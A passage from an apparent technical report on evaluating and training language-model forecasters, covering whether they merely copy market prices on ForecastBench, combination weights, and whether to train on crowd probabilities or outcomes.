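Football forecasting has the same problem. Researchers often give a model the bookmakers' odds and then compare its accuracy with the bookmakers'. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) argues that such a model deserves no credit for being almost as accurate as the bookmakers, because it started with their forecast and lost information by making it worse.

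A tester can compare a forecaster's score with the market price's score, run the forecaster with the price hidden, measure how closely its forecasts follow the price, and work out how much weight the forecaster and the price should each get in a combined forecast.

### The score for copying

*The copier line*, a forum post from August 2026, made the comparison for ForecastBench. Its pseudonymous author, Dominus, linked the code. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, but scores them against a fresher one, from the due date itself. On each question it subtracts the due-date price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The average difference, D, is zero for a forecaster as accurate as that price and negative for a more accurate one. The benchmark then converts D into an index:

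index = 100 × (1 − √(C + D)).

C is the due-date price's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 on August 11. Perfect forecasts would score 100, and forecasting 50% on every question would score 50.

Submitting the due-date price would give a D of zero and an index of 72.26. The price forecasters were shown is less accurate because it is ten days older. On the 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the older price scored 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so copying the shown price adds about 0.0076 to the score. That gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.93. A forecaster with an index below 70.93 would have done better by copying the price it was shown.

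| Forecaster | D | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the shown price | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Few others did as well. Dominus tested 527 forecasters and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The correction matters because some forecasters will beat the market by luck. About 90 were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of those had a real advantage, about two would still pass a significance test on average without the correction. Two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

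Dominus argues that those two results can fairly be read without the correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it was doing well on largely the same questions.

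Dominus describes the 442 forecasters as losing to the price they were shown, but the test was harsher than that. It uses D, which compares them with the fresher price, so an entry that faithfully copied the shown price could fail. Even so, on the published leaderboard, which has fewer entries, 204 of 273 (about three quarters) scored at or below the 70.93 that copying would get.

The score for copying also has to come from the same questions and date as the forecaster's score. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. The index fell because C rose by more than a third as harder questions resolved.

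Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, made a similar comparison on 200 older ForecastBench market questions, using an index without the difficulty adjustment. Copying the crowd forecast scored 81.5. Murphy's own system, which keeps a running summary of the evidence and updates its probability after each search, scored 83.8, and an earlier Cassi system scored 82.0. Two other systems, which each answered only half the questions, did slightly worse than copying. None of these differences from the crowd was statistically significant. Murphy's system did beat a simple baseline overall, but mainly because of questions based on data series, which have no crowd forecast to copy.

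### Hiding the price

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. *The copier line* reports that their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% to every question, and 68.1 with it. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs. But repeating the price would have scored 70.93, so the gain came from the price, and the models' adjustments to it made the forecast worse.

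A stronger system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater and described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), gave a different result. Ten AI agents search the news separately, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them and runs more searches to resolve them. It replaces the average of the ten with its own revised forecast only if it is highly confident in the change. The system then moves the forecast away from 50%, because the researchers found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%. For example, a forecast of 80% becomes about 92%.

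The researchers tested the effect of search and of market prices on 76 ForecastBench market questions. They blocked the main prediction market sites, so the system could not look up a price that they had hidden. These are the Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, the model did worse than the price even when it was shown the price, as ForecastBench's baselines did. With search, it did better than the price without being shown it, which copying can't explain. But 76 questions are far too few to establish a lead of 0.011. The events had also already happened, so some of the lead could have come from leakage.

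Alur and colleagues checked whether search results revealed information from after the forecast date, and estimated that about 1.65% did. On a larger set of ForecastBench questions, removing every forecast that an automated check had flagged made the score only 0.2% worse. In a week of live forecasting, where search can't reveal the outcome, the system scored 0.100 on the 64 markets that closed soon afterward, compared with 0.111 for the market. The system's lead is consistent with the earlier result, but the sample is too small to show that the lead is real.

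Running a forecaster without the market price shows how much the forecaster depends on that price. A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the forecaster adds nothing, because a good analyst would also do worse without the price, which summarizes a great deal of news.

### How closely the forecasts follow the price

The best-known evidence of copying comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus found correlations above 0.95 in 77 of 531 sets of forecasts, and above 0.99 in nine of those. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard had forecasts within half a percentage point of a market price 67% of the time.

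A high correlation with market prices is easier to get than it sounds. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and most competent forecasters would agree on those. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of 35 points, and a forecaster moves each one up or down by about 4 points after careful research. Its forecasts will still correlate with the prices at about 0.994. A forecaster can have a correlation of exactly 1 and still differ from every price except 50%, for example by halving each price's distance from 50%, which turns 60% into 55% and 90% into 70%.

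Close agreement also doesn't show where a forecast came from. The model and the traders may have read the same news. An outside entrant's system may have looked up the latest price, and entrants don't have to publish what information their systems had. A forecaster may also look at the price, do its own research and decide that the price is right, which isn't copying. One of the superforecasters wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right.

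But a very high correlation limits how much a forecaster can add. In the example with 4-point moves, the Brier score would improve by only 0.04², or 0.0016, even if every move was exactly right. To measure copying directly, a tester could show the model a false price, say 40% for the bill instead of 60%, and see how far its answer moves.

The AI system tied with the market in the *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, which used past meetings and took precautions against leakage. According to Good Judgment, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for its April 2026 forecast. Before the September 2025 meeting, it had named two such trackers as its starting points. The newspaper concluded that the system couldn't yet identify where the market was wrong and improve on it.

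The system tied with the market, as it would if it were copying the market's forecast, and its explanations also suggest copying. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its number, and any sensible person forecasting an interest rate decision would look at the market too. Showing that the system can't spot the market's errors would take a good number of meetings at which the market was clearly wrong, and the dozen or so meetings in the test can't have included many.

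People may have found errors in market prices that the AI missed. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* page quotes Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, who found that superforecasters beat the futures market on interest-rate decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead the following year. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. It argues that an AI system tied to market trackers can't do this, because it will move whenever the market does. That is true of a system that only copies the market price, but one that takes the price as an input could still discount a sudden swing. A tester can find out whether it does by checking the outcomes in cases where it disagrees with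 the market.

### Giving each forecast a weight

A forecaster can be less accurate than the price and still improve on it. Suppose there are many questions like the bill, on which the crowd forecast c is 60% and the model's forecast f is 75%. The user can combine them by starting from the crowd forecast and moving part of the way to the model's:

combined forecast = c + w(f − c).

The weight w is 0 if the user ignores the model and 1 if the user ignores the crowd. If 60% of these events happen, as the crowd forecast, the best weight is 0. If 75% happen, as the model forecast, it is 1. If 65% happen, the best weight is one third, because 65% is a third of the way from the crowd's forecast to the model's. The crowd then scores better than the model, because it is off by 5 points rather than 10, but the combined forecast of 65% scores better than either.

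Real forecasts differ by different amounts on different questions, so the tester estimates one weight from all of them. This is a regression of the outcomes on the two forecasts, with weights that add up to 1. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the solution for the Brier score. In this report's symbols it is

w = average of (f − c)(y − c) ÷ average of (f − c)².

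The numerator is positive if events tend to happen more often than the crowd expects when the model's forecast is higher than the crowd's, and less often when it is lower. A model whose forecasts differ from the crowd's at random gets a weight of about zero, however large the differences are. The combined forecast's advantage over the crowd is w² times the average of (f − c)². In the example, that is ⅓² × 0.15², or 0.0025.

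Alur and colleagues estimated these weights for the AIA Forecaster on two sets of questions:

| Questions | Forecaster's score | Price's score | Combined score | Forecaster's weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |
| 1,610 from more active markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |

On the ForecastBench questions, the price got almost no weight, and adding it made the forecasts slightly worse. The researchers conclude that it added nothing to their system's forecasts. But the version of the system that scored 0.075 already had the price, so it had probably used most of the information in the price already.

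In the more active markets, the system was clearly less accurate than the price, so a leaderboard would have ranked it below a forecaster that copied the price. It still received a third of the weight when the two were combined, and the combination beat the price by about 0.005. According to the formula, a weight of 0.33 could produce these scores only if the system and the price differed by about 21 points on a typical question, so the system was doing something quite different from copying.

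There are two reasons to treat the exact weight with caution. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so many shared an outcome. Any leakage would also raise the forecaster's weight, because a leaked outcome is information that the price didn't contain.

### Why independent errors matter

The AIA Forecaster helped because some of its errors differed from the market's. Suppose the price is typically 10 percentage points away from the best probability, which adds 0.10², or 0.01, to its expected Brier score. If a second forecast is just as inaccurate but its errors are independent, averaging them cuts the variance of the error in half, so the error adds only 0.005. If the second forecast just copies the price, the average still adds 0.01.

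Combining a second forecast with the market price can help even if the second forecast is less accurate. Suppose it is typically off by about 14 points, so that its errors have twice the variance of the price's. Used alone, it would add 0.02 to the expected Brier score, compared with 0.01 for the price. If the two sets of errors are independent, the best combination gives the second forecast a weight of one third and adds about 0.0067. The AIA Forecaster got about the same weight.

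The benefit shrinks as the errors become more alike:

| Correlation between the two forecasts' errors | Best weight for the less accurate forecast | Error added by the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.0067 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.0090 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 0.0100 |

Once the correlation reaches about 0.71, a forecaster this inaccurate adds nothing to the crowd forecast, even though its answers still differ from the price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) similarly distinguishes between models whose errors are only weakly correlated, which are helpful to combine, and models whose estimates are merely spread out.

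A mistaken belief that a model has picked up from people, and that the traders also hold, will therefore remain in the combined forecast.

### Where language models add most

Tiwari and colleagues tested four openly available language models on 4,974 resolved questions. The models couldn't use search and weren't shown the outside forecasts, which came from prediction markets, forecasting crowds and, for data series, statistical models.

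The researchers first corrected the outside forecasts using their past record. Otherwise, a model could be given weight just for fixing a simple bias. If a market's prices were always too close to 50%, for example, a model could improve the forecasts by making those prices more extreme, without adding any new information about the events. A tester could make that correction without a language model. Alur and colleagues used the uncorrected price, so such a bias may explain part of their system's weight.

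Even after the correction, adding the language models improved on the outside forecast. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the outside forecast's 0.0757. Combining all four models with the outside forecast lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On a further 1,173 questions from 2026, the improvement was about the same size, but the interval just included zero.

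The models helped much more on Manifold, where people trade with play money, than on Polymarket. They lowered the score from 0.0731 to 0.0694 on Manifold and from 0.0601 to 0.0597 on Polymarket, where the change could easily be chance. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked market and crowd questions by number of participants or amount traded. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the least active quarter of the questions and 0.03 in the most active. Active markets may differ from inactive ones in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that more traders leave less for a model to improve.

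The AIA Forecaster's weight of 0.33 in "liquid" markets looks like an exception, but a market qualified as liquid with only 5,000 contracts traded, and that many $1 contracts cost less than $5,000. Unlike Tiwari's models, the system could also search the news.

Tiwari and colleagues then ran the same 4,974 questions again with the outside forecast shown to the models:

| | Outside forecast hidden | Outside forecast shown |
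|---|---|---|
| Models' own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
| Correlation with the outside forecast | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average difference from it | 12.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Improvement from combining the two | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |

Seeing the outside forecast made the models more accurate, but it made their predictions about half as useful to someone who already had that forecast. The models probably moved towards it even where their own estimates would have corrected it, though the researchers caution that imitation may not be the only cause.

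Someone who wants the model to combine its own forecast with the price into a single number should therefore show it the price. But if someone has past results to estimate the weights from, they should get the model's forecast with the price hidden, then combine the two themselves.

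## Choosing the training label: the crowd's probability or the outcome

A developer training a model to improve on the market price must choose a label to compare its forecasts with. For the bill, the label can be the outcome (1 or 0) or the crowd's 60%. The ideal label would be p, the 75% that the evidence supports, but nobody can observe it.

Under the Brier score, each training example pulls the forecast towards its label, in proportion to the distance between them. Suppose the model currently says 60%, and 75% of such bills pass. When a bill passes, the outcome pulls the forecast up by 0.40, and when one fails, the outcome pulls it down by 0.60. The average pull is 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 upward, which is the distance from 60% to 75%. Outcomes are therefore right on average, but each pull is much larger than it should be, and one in four is in the wrong direction. The crowd's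 label doesn't add this noise, but it keeps the forecast at 60%.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), describes training on market prices instead of outcomes as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance. Prices are also more plentiful than outcomes. A question that stays open for six months has one outcome and about 180 daily prices, although most of them repeat the previous day's price.

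Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that squared error against a substitute for the outcome is strictly proper only if the substitute is unbiased. Across all questions with a true probability of 75%, for example, the substitute must average 75%, though it can be wrong on every one of them. Outcomes meet this condition even though they are always 0 or 1. A crowd forecast would meet it if its errors cancelled out, but the researchers expect any real crowd average to be slightly biased.

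A small bias can be worth accepting when data are scarce. Witkowski and colleagues scored 426 forecasters on 98 geopolitical questions against the crowd's average, which they had moved further from 50% to make it more accurate (60% became 69%). They found that when there were few questions, these scores identified good forecasters about as well as scores against the outcomes did.

### How many outcomes it takes to beat the crowd

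Suppose an event's true probability is 0.20 and the crowd's estimate is 0.25. A model that learns the crowd's estimate has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025. A single outcome is a far worse label, because its expected squared distance from 0.20 is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. But the average of N independent outcomes with the same probability has an expected squared error of 0.16/N. This equals the crowd's error at N = 64, so outcomes are the better label when there are more than 64 comparable questions.

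That number depends heavily on how wrong the crowd is. If the crowd is off by one percentage point instead of five, it takes more than 1,600 questions for outcomes to be the better label. If the crowd is off by ten points, it takes more than 16. For questions like the bill, where the crowd is off by 15 points, nine are enough.

Deciding which questions are comparable is harder. US presidential elections happen every four years, so 64 of them would take more than 250 years. Elections in other countries add cases, but each has its own circumstances. Asking 64 questions about one election doesn't help much either, because the answers depend on each other.

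But a model doesn't need 64 nearly identical questions if the crowd makes the same mistake on many different ones. Suppose traders usually overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen before a deadline. A model could learn to correct this from questions about treaties, product launches and resignations. Training on outcomes can fix a widespread mistake like this fairly quickly, but a model might never see enough questions about one country's senate to correct a mistake the crowd makes only there.

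*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained several models on the outcomes of 84 prediction markets. The models received the latest price, trading volume and other data, so they could have matched the price's accuracy by repeating it. On 18 new markets, none of them beat the price's Brier score of 0.162. Eighty-four dissimilar markets were probably too few for the models to learn reliable corrections to the price, though 18 markets were also too few to detect a modest improvement.

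### A price from a later date

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call p the "hidden probability" and consider a third label, the market price at some date after the question was asked. The model still has to forecast from the information available when the question was asked.

Their example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft and return it from Earth orbit by June 2024. In their model of it, early tests go well or badly by February, and the outcome is known in March. If π is the probability that the tests go well, β the probability of success if they do, and α the probability of success if they don't, the hidden probability in December is

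p = (1 − π)α + πβ.

Suppose π is 0.6, α is 0.3 and β is 0.9, which makes p 0.66. Traders have α and β right but are too optimistic about the tests and put π at 0.8, so the December price is 0.78. The February price will be 0.90 if the tests went well and 0.30 if they went badly. Since the tests actually go well 60% of the time, the February price averages 0.66 over many similar launches.

| Label | Average | Variance | Questions needed to beat the December price |
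|---|---|---|---|
| December price | 0.78 | 0 | – |
| February price | 0.66 | 0.086 | 7 |
| Outcome | 0.66 | 0.224 | 16 |

The February price corrects the traders' mistake about the tests, just as outcomes would, but with less than half the variance. It wouldn't correct a mistake about α or β. If traders overestimated the chance of success after good tests, only the outcomes would show it.

Lee and colleagues simulated this model with random errors in the traders' estimates. The price on the question date was the best label when there were few questions, and the outcome was best when there were many. In some cases, the later price was best for an intermediate number of questions. They chose the size of the errors to illustrate the trade-off and didn't train a language model, so it is unclear how often a later price would be the best label in practice.

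### What a model can learn from prices alone

A model whose only label is the market price scores best by predicting that price. It can copy the price if the prompt includes it, but otherwise it has to work the price out from the evidence, which is a more useful skill.

Such a model can even become more accurate than the prices it learned from. Suppose 100 bills each have a 75% chance of passing, but few people trade on them, so their prices scatter between 65% and 85% and average 75%. A model that can't predict the scatter will do best by answering 75% every time, which is more accurate than almost all of the prices. Similarly, the chess models could outplay the weak players they had learned from because those players' errors were scattered.

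If the prices scatter around 60% instead, the model will learn to predict 60%. Any step towards 75% increases its penalty, and training on more questions only reinforces the 60% forecast. Lee and colleagues recommend using prices together with outcomes because a model trained only on prices would have difficulty beating the market.

Another option is to correct the bias in the price. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) develops scores that correct for bias in a substitute for the outcome, so that on average they rank forecasters as the real outcomes would. But the correction requires an estimate of the substitute's errors, which are hard to estimate when they differ from question to question, as was the case in Manifold's self-prediction markets.

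### Levy's experiments

Amit Levy tried both kinds of label in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis at the University of Oxford. Levy first measured how much the noise in outcomes slows learning, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on them in three ways:

- In the regular version, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one.
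- In the coin-flip version, Levy treated the correct answer as a percentage. If it was 40, the label was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise.
- In the format-only version, the model got a reward for laying out its answer properly, whether or not it was correct.

The regular version answered correctly about 75% of the time, and the format-only version about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged about 65% after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. So training on coin flips was usually a little worse than format-only training, which gave the model no information about the answers.

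This experiment compares outcomes with the true probability as training labels, but no developer has the true probability. A fairer test of market prices would have made the noise-free labels consistently wrong, for example by adding 5 to every answer. The result shows that noise does harm in a short training run, but the experiment doesn't measure the harm from the crowd's bias.

For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket and used their current prices as labels. The models saw each question with a short summary of the news, written by another AI system. The penalty was the log score with the price c in place of the outcome:

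−c ln f − (1 − c) ln(1 − f).

These are the average penalties on the last 128 questions, where lower is better:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.661 | 0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.975 | 0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.995 | 0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

All three small models scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, although the 7-billion-parameter model's result varied a lot between runs. Levy describes this as better forecasting performance, but the penalty measures only how close the forecasts are to Polymarket's prices. For the bill, the more accurate forecast of 75% would get a penalty of 0.727, higher than the 0.673 for matching the crowd's 60%.

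Unlike Claude, the Qwen models had also been trained to match Polymarket's prices. Some of their lead may come from learning what those prices usually look like. The comparison doesn't include scores against the outcomes, so it can't show which model predicts events better.

The lead also depended on the models having little information. After training, the larger Qwen models did no better than the smallest, and Levy takes this as a sign that the news summaries were limiting them all. One summary wrongly implied that a market on whether Israel or Iran would break a ceasefire had already resolved "yes", and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did.

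Levy had also tried training on outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus and letting the models read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models learned to answer 50% to every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributes this to outcomes being too noisy for training on this scale. But a model that learned only how often the events happened would beat 0.25 unless exactly half of them did, so noise may not have been the only problem. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did improve a model's forecasts by training on outcomes alone.

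On October 25, 2026, Levy added a note that weakens the case against training on outcomes. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for training, compares several forecasts the model writes for the same question. The usual version divides the forecasts' scores by their spread within each group, and research published in 2025 showed that omitting this step improves calibration. Levy had kept the step, and now believes that this weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

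The division makes every pull on the forecast about equally strong. If three in four similar bills pass and the model forecasts 75%, the upward pulls should be small and the downward ones large, so that they balance. After the division, three equal upward pulls outweigh one downward pull, and the forecast keeps rising past 75%. Price labels avoid this problem because every pull is towards the same number. The comparison therefore put outcomes at a disadvantage, although a fault that pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% doesn't obviously explain why they settled at 50%.

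The note also reports that eight of the 1,024 news summaries contained the current market price or something close to it. Those summaries could account for at most 0.039 of the gap between two models, much less than the small models' lead over Claude.

### Mixing the two labels

A developer can also use a weighted average of the crowd forecast and the outcome as the label:

label = wc + (1 − w)y.

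With the Brier score, the best forecast is then wc + (1 − w)p. If w is 0.3, the model keeps 30% of the crowd's error, and the best forecast for the bill is 70.5%. The model's squared bias is only 9% of the crowd's, and the label's variance is 49% of the outcome's. When data are scarce, this reduction in variance is worth the added bias.

The best weight depends on the number of comparable questions. This table uses the earlier example, in which the true probability is 0.20 and the crowd says 0.25:

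| Comparable questions | Error with crowd label | Error with outcomes | Best weight on the crowd | Error with best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 80% | 0.0020 |
| 64 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 50% | 0.0013 |
| 640 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | 9% | 0.0002 |

The best mix of the two labels beats either one alone every time. Developers can't calculate exactly how much weight to give the crowd's probability, because they don't know the crowd's error in advance, but the weight should fall as data accumulate. As Lee and colleagues suggest, it should also be lower for markets with few participants, because prices there are less reliable.

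Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, combined the crowd's probability and the outcome in a different way. They had language models write many forecasts, each with its reasoning, for questions that had already resolved. They kept a forecast for training only if its Brier score, which measures error against the outcome, was better than the crowd's and its probability was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's. They then trained the model to give the average of that forecast and the crowd's.

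Suppose the crowd gives the bill a 60% chance of passing, and it passes. A forecast of 55% scores worse than the crowd's, so the researchers would discard it. They would also discard 90%, which scores better but is too far from the crowd's forecast. They would keep 70% but lower it to 65% for use as the training target. No target could be more than 7.5 points from the crowd's forecast, so the model would never learn to forecast 75% from this bill.

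These limits were there to prevent overconfidence. Even if the crowd's 60% is exactly right, the rule selects forecasts above 60% whenever the bill passes, which happens more often than not, so the average target is a little too high. If the original forecasts are spread evenly around 60%, the two limits keep this error below one percentage point.

The rule left 13,253 of 73,632 forecasts, and Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. Their full system combined forecasts from this model and an untrained version of GPT-4, both of which read news articles. On 914 later questions, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.186 without the trained model and 0.149 for the crowd. The system beat the crowd, scoring 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247, on the 22% of forecasts where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%, the question was in its early stages, and the system had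 found at least five relevant articles.

Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's, with four times as much weight on the crowd, gave a score of 0.146, slightly better than the crowd's alone. Without the trained model, the combined score was 0.148, so the training seems to account for about two thirds of that small gain, though differences this small could easily be chance. Halawi and colleagues didn't train a model on outcomes alone or crowd forecasts alone, so it is unclear how much combining the two in training helped.

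*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses mixed labels for a smaller task, training a separate model to correct another model's forecasts. It does this once with outcomes alone and once with both outcomes and human forecasts. Xu et al. report that this kind of correction did better than training a model specifically to forecast.

A newer system shows more directly what prices can add to outcomes as training labels. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced company takeovers would go through. Share prices provide a crowd forecast of this. If a buyer offers $50 a share for a company that traded at $40 before the announcement, and the shares now trade at $48, the price has risen 80% of the way to the offer. If we ignore interest and wider market movements, this means investors give the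 deal about an 80% chance.

For a forecast made when the deal was announced, the label was a weighted average of the market's probability seven days later (30%) and the outcome (70%). For later forecasts, the market's weight fell to zero as the deal approached its end. If the market's probability of success was 80% after a week, the label for the probability of failure was 76% if the deal failed and 6% if it succeeded. The week's delay gave investors time to absorb the news, much as using the later price does in Lee and colleagues' example.

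Jajal and colleagues trained the final system on 1,244 deals and tested it on 404 later ones. They used a Brier score that gives successful and failed deals equal total weight, although about 84% of deals went through as announced:

| Forecaster | Class-balanced Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained system | 0.151 |
| Trained system, outcomes without prices in the label | 0.181 |
| Market's probability, corrected using past deals | 0.199 |
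| GPT-4o before training, with the same information | 0.201 |

Leaving out the prices worsened the score by 0.030, slightly more than the 0.026 lost by halving the training data. The score worsened because calibration error rose from 0.039 to 0.081, even though the system became slightly better at separating riskier deals from safer ones. This fits the idea that the prices mainly kept the model from becoming overconfident.

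Including prices in the labels also didn't make the system copy the market. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.36 with the market's probabilities, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o before training. Besides the labels, GPT-4o learned from written analyses by a second model, which had seen how each deal turned out and used that to pick the evidence that mattered. Without that hindsight, the score was 0.183.

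The win over the market also depends on how Jajal and colleagues scored the forecasts. About 58 failed deals made up half of the total score, so a few unusual cases could affect it substantially. The weighting also makes the score improper for the real probabilities. If 86% of deals succeed, the best forecast for a typical deal under this score is 50%, not 86%. The training data overrepresented failed deals, which helps with such a score, though the system still scored 0.170 without that step. It also beat the market, 0.178 to 0.240, on a score weighted by the profit available from a correct forecast. But the results tables contain only weighted scores, so it's unclear whether the system's probabilities would beat the market's on the ordinary Brier score.

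## Training on outcomes: results and failures

Training on outcomes can correct mistakes that traders keep making, but outcomes are noisy. When Levy trained models on them in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Since 2025, several groups have had better results, usually with thousands of questions and a small but important change to the reinforcement learning.

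### From a news story to a training step

Prediction markets produce too few questions for large-scale training, so some developers have language models write them from the news. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) started with about 248,000 articles. One model wrote three questions about each, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a given date. A second model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and picked the best of the rest. More than 40% of the questions it picked contained the answer word for word, and it rewrote any that gave the answer away. Of about 745,000 questions, 52,183 passed these and other filters.

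The developer then has to hide from the model anything that happened after the forecast date. The event must be later than the model's training text, and any news the model reads must be earlier than the forecast. Search engines can return pages that have since been updated, so Chandak and colleagues took articles from stored monthly snapshots, and they used nothing from the last month before a question resolved. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also limited the question writer to news from before the forecast date, so that its questions couldn't hint at their answers. A separate model with access to later news looked up what had happened.

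Next, the model writes several forecasts of the same event, often four or eight, each with its own reasoning. Suppose it gives the bill 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. After the vote, each forecast's reward is the negative of its Brier penalty, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from it. If the bill passes, the penalties are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, with an average of 0.075, so the 90% forecast scores 0.065 above average. Training makes the above-average forecasts and the reasoning behind them more likely, and the others less likely.

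| Forecast | Result if the bill passes | Result if it fails | Average when 75% of such bills pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.01 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.01 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.01 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.01 |

Training favours the 90% forecast if the bill passes and the 60% forecast if it fails. On average, it favours 70% and 80%, the two forecasts closest to the true probability. The average push is only 0.01, while the push from a single outcome can be as large as 0.235, so the model needs to train on a great many questions.

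Repeating questions during training can also lead a model to memorise the outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues saw this begin on a second pass, so they showed the model each question only once, in date order.

### Beating models, crowds and markets

Two other experiments followed much the same procedure. The forecasting company Mantic described one in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. In *Do Your Own Research* (October 2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model that chose its own searches instead of reading news collected for it.

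All the trained models did better than they had before training, and most did at least as well as some larger model. None of them beat a crowd or a market. The scores in this table are Brier scores, and lower is better:

| Experiment | Model and size | Training questions | Test questions | Against other models | Against crowd or market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 10,000 from Polymarket, about 100,000 generated | 1,265 from Polymarket | Beat OpenAI's o1, 0.190 to 0.202 | Lost to the market's 0.151 |
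| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120 generated | 293 from Metaculus | Beat a Qwen3 model seven times its size, 0.179 to 0.211 | Not compared |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 52,183 generated, 2,000 from Metaculus | 302 generated | Beat GPT-OSS-120B on an adapted Brier score | Not compared |
| Mantic | GPT-OSS, 120 billion | About 10,000 generated | Metaculus bot tournament, Q2 2025 | Slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro | Not compared |
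| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 2,113 from Polymarket | 265 from Polymarket | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 0.254 to 0.256 | Lost to the market's 0.189 |

The 2025 model's lead over o1 is statistically significant, but its score of 0.190 comes from combining seven runs. A model trained in the same way on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone scored 0.199. Turtel and colleagues also simulated betting on every test question, and the combined forecasts made $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The profit is plausible even though the model scored worse than the market overall, but the untrained model made money too. The simulation let each model buy at the last quoted price plus one cent, and if some of those prices were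 out of date, any forecaster that had read the news would have appeared more skilled than it was.

*Future-as-Label* comes from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because it developed the training method and generates the questions. The paper's main result is that training improved the model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. Before training, the model scored barely better than it would have by answering 50% every time.

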